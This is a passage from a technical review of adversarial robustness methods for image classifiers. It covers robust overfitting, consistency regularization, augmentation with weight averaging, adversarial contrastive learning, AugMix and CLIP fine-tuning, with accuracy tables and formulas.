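Some of these experiments compare attacked copies of a picture, while others compare only clean ones. Agreement on clean copies by itself gives almost no robustness.

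### Robust overfitting

Much of this work tries to reduce overfitting in adversarial training. According to *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (2021), adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks classified nearly 100% of attacked training images correctly, but typically fewer than 50% of attacked test images. Longer training can cause robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images falls while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Accuracy on clean images keeps improving in both sets, so a developer who tracks only clean accuracy won't notice the problem.

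The usual remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best under attack on held-out images. The 2025 survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* still calls robust overfitting "a dominant phenomenon" in adversarial training.

### Agreement between two attacked copies

Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, add an agreement penalty to adversarial training. They apply two random augmentations, $T_1$ and $T_2$, to each training picture $x$. A ten-step PGD attack at 8/255 then computes a separate perturbation $\delta_i$ for each copy. The training loss is

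$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2} L\big(\theta, T_i(x)+\delta_i, y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(\hat p_1, \hat p_2).$$

The first part is ordinary adversarial training, averaged over the two copies. In the second part, $\hat p_i$ is the network's prediction on attacked copy $i$, and the weight $\lambda$ is 1 in most of their experiments. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two predictions are from their mean $m$:

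$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \frac{p+q}{2}.$$

For two views, this is the same Kullback–Leibler term that R-TPT removes from its objective at test time. In training, the true label counteracts the pull of a confident wrong prediction.

The JS penalty adds information that the label doesn't provide. Suppose one attacked copy of a cat gives cat, dog and fox probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The classification loss is the same for both because it depends only on the probability of cat, but the JS penalty also depends on the differences in the dog and fox probabilities.

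Tack and colleagues sharpen the predictions with a temperature of 0.5 before comparing them, as SCC does. They do this because adversarially trained networks tend to give less confident predictions. Sharpening changes the first prediction to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and raises the penalty from 0.052 to 0.080.

They match attacked predictions because an attack's outcome depends on the picture. When the network misclassified an attacked image, 77.45% of the time it predicted the wrong class it had scored highest on the clean image. With nine wrong classes, chance would give about 11%.

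### How much does agreement add?

The table shows percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. "New" combines the agreement penalty with AutoAugment, a set of colour changes, geometric changes and blanked-out squares. "Old" uses only random crops and flips. The small network is a PreAct-ResNet-18, and the large one is a WideResNet-34-10.

| Data, network and method | End of training, old | End of training, new | Best checkpoint, old | Best checkpoint, new |
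|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small, standard | 40.43 | 48.57 | 47.63 | 49.05 |
| CIFAR-10, small, TRADES | 46.32 | 47.68 | 49.32 | 49.01 |
| CIFAR-10, large, standard | 45.62 | 52.36 | 51.24 | 54.08 |
| CIFAR-10, large, TRADES | 46.17 | 51.94 | 53.02 | 53.11 |
| CIFAR-100, small, standard | 19.85 | 24.55 | 25.38 | 25.52 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, small, standard | 9.63 | 15.69 | 16.03 | 16.90 |

The new training nearly eliminates robust overfitting in the first row, where accuracy falls by 0.48 points after its peak instead of 7.20. Across these six comparisons and two more with MART, it adds an average of 5.7 points at the end of training but only 1.2 at the best checkpoint. Early stopping alone would therefore have achieved most of the improvement. The best checkpoints may look slightly too good in both cases because Tack and colleagues chose them without a separate validation set.

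Most of the gain in robustness comes from AutoAugment, not the agreement penalty. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, the small network's accuracy under the PGD-100 attack was 44.86% with crops and flips. Blanking out squares of the image raised it to 49.95%, the full AutoAugment set raised it to 55.18%, and adding the agreement penalty raised it to 56.38%. The penalty accounts for 1.2 of the 11.5 points gained. Results varied by only about 0.2 points over five training runs, so the penalty's effect is probably real.

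That gain depends on attacking both copies. When Tack and colleagues applied the penalty to clean augmented copies, while still training on attacked images, accuracy under PGD-100 fell from 55.18% to 53.11% and clean accuracy rose from 85.41% to 88.01%. Attacking only one copy gave a robust accuracy of 53.20%.

The form of the penalty also matters, because a network can satisfy it by giving nearly uniform predictions for every image, which agree almost perfectly across views. When Tack and colleagues tried a one-directional Kullback–Leibler penalty with TRADES, the network's average confidence on clean images dropped to 0.37. Accuracy rose from 50.83% to 53.58% under PGD-100 but fell from 46.32% to 43.25% under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have made a harmful change look like an improvement.

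Computing two attacks per picture doubles the computation in each pass through the data. Halving the number of passes offsets this and lowers accuracy under AutoAttack only from 48.57% to 48.50%. Another method for reducing robust overfitting, which also perturbs the network's weights during training, did slightly better under AutoAttack (49.60%) but had lower clean accuracy (80.34%, compared with 86.45%).

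Later work has used other pairs of predictions. *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization* (2022) matches the network's output on an attacked image to an ensemble teacher's output on the clean one. *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (2025) trains a video classifier to agree across weakly and strongly augmented clips, and reports a reduction in robust overfitting. Its evidence comes from the one-step FGSM attack, which is too weak to show how much robustness remains.

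### Augmentation and averaged weights

Several groups had found that augmentation beyond crops and flips didn't help adversarial training. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, showed that it can help considerably if the final network uses averaged weights. After every training step, they update a second set of weights $\theta'$:

$$\theta' \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta' + 0.001\,\theta .$$

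These averaged weights, which mostly reflect the last thousand or so steps, are used for classification. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under a combination of attacks about as strong as AutoAttack. CutMix replaces a rectangle of one picture with part of another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area. The CutMix result without averaged weights is calculated from the gain Rebuffi and colleagues report for an ensemble of two such networks.

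| Augmentation | Final weights | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27 | 49.74 |
| Padded crops | 53.66 | 54.44 |
| CutMix | 52.53 | 57.50 |

CutMix lowers robust accuracy by about one percentage point without weight averaging but raises it by three when weights are averaged. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier paper from the same group, also reports that other augmentations slow robust overfitting but do no better than early stopping.

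Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by treating averaged weights as a low-compute ensemble of snapshots of the network from different points in training. An ensemble works best when its members are equally good but make different mistakes. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays level late in training, while the errors keep changing. Three snapshots from one training run each made an average of 888 errors on 10,000 test images that neither of the others made. With padded crops alone, the later snapshots are worse, and averaging over too many of them lowers robust accuracy.

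This ensemble is a single network at test time, so unlike view averaging, it needs no extra computation. Its robustness held up in the checks for obfuscated gradients. Square Attack found no adversarial images that the gradient attacks had missed, and accuracy levelled off after about 50 attack steps.

### Which augmentations help

CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another, gave the best robust accuracy of any single augmentation, at 57.50%. Adding a selection of colour and geometric changes raised this to 58.09%. MixUp, which blends two whole pictures, reached 55.62%. Rebuffi and colleagues suspect that blending destroys fine local detail that a robust network needs and that pasting preserves.

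Their tests of separate colour changes partly support this. Inverting the colours lowered robust accuracy by 5.2 to 6.8 points relative to the median augmentation, and reducing the number of brightness levels lowered it by up to 4.2. They also count solarising, which inverts only the brighter pixels, as harmful, but the evidence for that is weaker. Solarising lowered robust accuracy by 2.15 points at one strength and raised it by 0.49 at another, on only 1,024 validation images. Changes in brightness and contrast gave small gains.

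During training, the picture has to be augmented before it is attacked. Rebuffi and colleagues found the reverse order significantly worse, because pasting or cropping destroys the perturbation, so the network learns from weaker attacks. The perturbation's dependence on the view helps a defender against a non-adaptive attack but hinders training.

Larger networks benefited somewhat more from CutMix. It added 1.76 points of robust accuracy to a ResNet-18 and between 2.90 and 3.56 points to four wide residual networks. The ResNet-18 also lost 2.55 points of clean accuracy, while the wide networks gained. The largest network, with 267 million parameters, reached 60.07% robust accuracy, a record in 2021 for training without extra data. The best models on RobustBench have since scored well above that.

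Extra pictures can replace some of this augmentation. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 outside photographs, labelled by a classifier, robust overfitting disappeared even without averaged weights. With these photographs, CutMix lowered robust accuracy from 63.05% to 62.06% on a network with 36 million parameters, but raised it from 65.88% to 66.56% on the largest one. The researchers think the smaller network lacked the capacity to learn from both sources of variety. Images made by a generator might also make CutMix less useful, since they add variety too.

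How much pasting helps also depends on what the pictures show. CutMix added only 0.49 points on photographs of house numbers, where a pasted rectangle can introduce digits that the label doesn't describe.

### An attacked copy as one more view

Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise views of the same picture without any class labels. SimCLR, a widely used method, makes two augmented views of each picture and computes their embeddings $z$ and $z'$. For a temperature $t$ and the embeddings $z_n$ of other pictures, the loss is

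$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(z,z')/t}}{e^{\cos(z,z')/t} + \sum_n e^{\cos(z,z_n)/t}} .$$

Mao and colleagues' test-time correction lowers a loss of this kind. To classify images, the developer freezes the network and trains a single linear layer on labelled examples.

*Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) uses this loss for the attack as well as for training. Its method, RoCL, perturbs a view so that the network confuses it with other pictures. The attacked copy becomes a third view, and the network is trained to represent all three similarly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RoCL kept 40.27% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 44.50% for adversarial training with labels.

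In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021), Fan, Liu and colleagues tested RoCL and similar methods with AutoAttack. Their own method, AdvCL, compares two clean crops, an attacked full picture, and a copy containing only the picture's fine detail. It also trains on artificial labels made by clustering similar pictures. ACL comes from *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020). The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent for a linear layer trained on clean images on top of a frozen network.

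| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, with labels | 79.77 | 44.40 | 42.22 |
| RoCL | 79.90 | 39.54 | 28.38 |
| ACL | 77.88 | 42.87 | 39.13 |
| AdvCL | 80.85 | 50.45 | 42.57 |

AdvCL leads ordinary adversarial training by six points under PGD but by only 0.35 under AutoAttack. RoCL loses 11 points when AutoAttack replaces PGD. PGD evidently misses many perturbations that fool these networks, so it makes the contrastive methods look much more robust than they are. Still, AdvCL matches labelled training without using class labels, which is an achievement. When Fan and colleagues instead followed the first stage with adversarial training of the whole network, accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.77% if the first stage was AdvCL and 46.19% if it had used labels.

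In AdvCL, attacking the full picture instead of the crops seems to matter most. Accuracy under PGD rose from 42.48% with both crops attacked to 50.19% with clean crops and an additional, attacked full picture. Fan and colleagues argue that contrastive crops often show only a small part of a picture, while the attacker at test time perturbs all of it. But Kim and colleagues found the opposite in RoCL, where using the original picture for the attack lowered robust accuracy from 40.27% to 36.60%. The benefit may therefore depend on AdvCL's other components, and both comparisons lack AutoAttack results.

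Kim and colleagues also averaged RoCL's features over random views at test time, which should suit a network trained to place those views close together. Averaging raised clean accuracy by 0.40 points and accuracy under a transferred attack by 0.10. Under EOT, accuracy was 33.24%, seven points below the single-view network's 40.27% under PGD-20. The two attacks may differ in other ways, but there is no sign in this comparison that averaging helped.

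### Clean agreement without adversarial examples

SimCLR is trained to do little except agree across clean views, which makes it a simple test of whether such agreement is enough for robustness. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, its accuracy was 91.25% on clean images and 0.63% under attack at 8/255, compared with 0.00% under attack for an ordinary classifier.

*AugMix* (2019) applies the same idea to training with labels. As *AugMax* (2021) describes it, AugMix sends a picture through three parallel chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotation or a contrast change, then blends the results with the original using random weights. A Jensen–Shannon penalty makes the network's predictions on the original and the blended copies agree. This is meant to make the network robust to accidental damage, such as blur, snow or sensor noise.

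In *AugRmixAT*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) measured how a network trained with AugMix responds to attacks at about 8/255. The table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent. The last column is the mean error rate over 19 kinds of accidental damage, so lower is better.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | Error on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.06 | 56.30 | 5.10 | 0.76 | 22.71 |
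| MixUp | 97.12 | 65.71 | 14.21 | 2.99 | 17.65 |
| AugMix | 96.49 | 53.38 | 4.01 | 0.23 | 8.33 |
| Adversarial | 87.06 | 59.04 | 62.13 | 51.11 | 22.40 |

AugMix was designed for damaged images, and it cuts the error on them by almost two-thirds. It gives no protection against PGD-20, where its accuracy is slightly below that of ordinary training. Its accuracy under this attack is only 0.38% on CIFAR-100, so testing with AutoAttack could hardly change the conclusion.

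The columns also show that results under a weak attack can be misleading. MixUp appears more robust than adversarial training under FGSM, but its accuracy falls to 2.99% under PGD-20. PGD-10 is also too weak here, because ten steps of 0.003 can't quite reach the budget of 0.031. *SaliencyMix* (2020) claims that its augmentation significantly improves adversarial robustness based on a 1.96-point lead over CutMix under FGSM, but a lead of that size is almost no evidence of robustness under PGD.

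A network can make consistent predictions across random views and still be vulnerable because random changes, like the noise added to CLIP's images, rarely point in the attacker's direction. By the same approximation, an attack on a 32×32 colour image has about 77 times the effect of random noise with the same limit. Training could therefore make the effect of such noise negligible and still leave the network open to attack. Rotations and colour changes are larger than this noise, but they are also chosen without using the gradient. Adversarial training works because it searches for the harmful direction at every step.

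Even perfect agreement wouldn't help, since a perturbation that fooled one view would then fool them all.

Adding attacked images to the training data gives a very different result. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* reports 52.38% robust accuracy for AugMix combined with adversarial training and 52.82% for its own method. AugRmixAT, which adds attacked and mixed images to AugMix's blended ones, scored 57.50% under PGD-20 and 89.14% on clean images. A second version scored 53.21% and 98.17%, which would be remarkable if it held up, but its accuracy under attack fell by 13 points between PGD-10 and PGD-20, so a longer attack might well lower it further.

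### Consistency in fine-tuning CLIP

Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP has to preserve its ability to recognise classes that weren't in the fine-tuning data. TeCoA attacks ImageNet pictures and trains the image encoder to classify them correctly, using only the classification loss. PMG-AFT adds two terms guided by the original CLIP, which Xing and colleagues describe as a way to improve results on both clean and attacked images. In the earlier comparison, PMG-AFT scored about two points higher than TeCoA under attack at 1/255.

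*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) takes a similar approach. One loss term matches the tuned model's predictions on attacked images to the frozen original's predictions on the clean ones. Another keeps the two models' image features close on attacked images, to limit how much fine-tuning changes the encoder. Because the frozen model acts as a teacher, the tuned model may learn its mistakes as well as its general knowledge.

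Other recent work changes what the attacked image has to match. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) proposes guiding fine-tuning with better text than the usual class templates. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) models adversarial fine-tuning on CLIP's original contrastive training with images and captions. All these methods mainly compare an attacked image with a text or with the original model's output. No published work seems to have tested CLIP with the penalty that Tack and colleagues used, which compares two separately augmented and attacked copies of an image.
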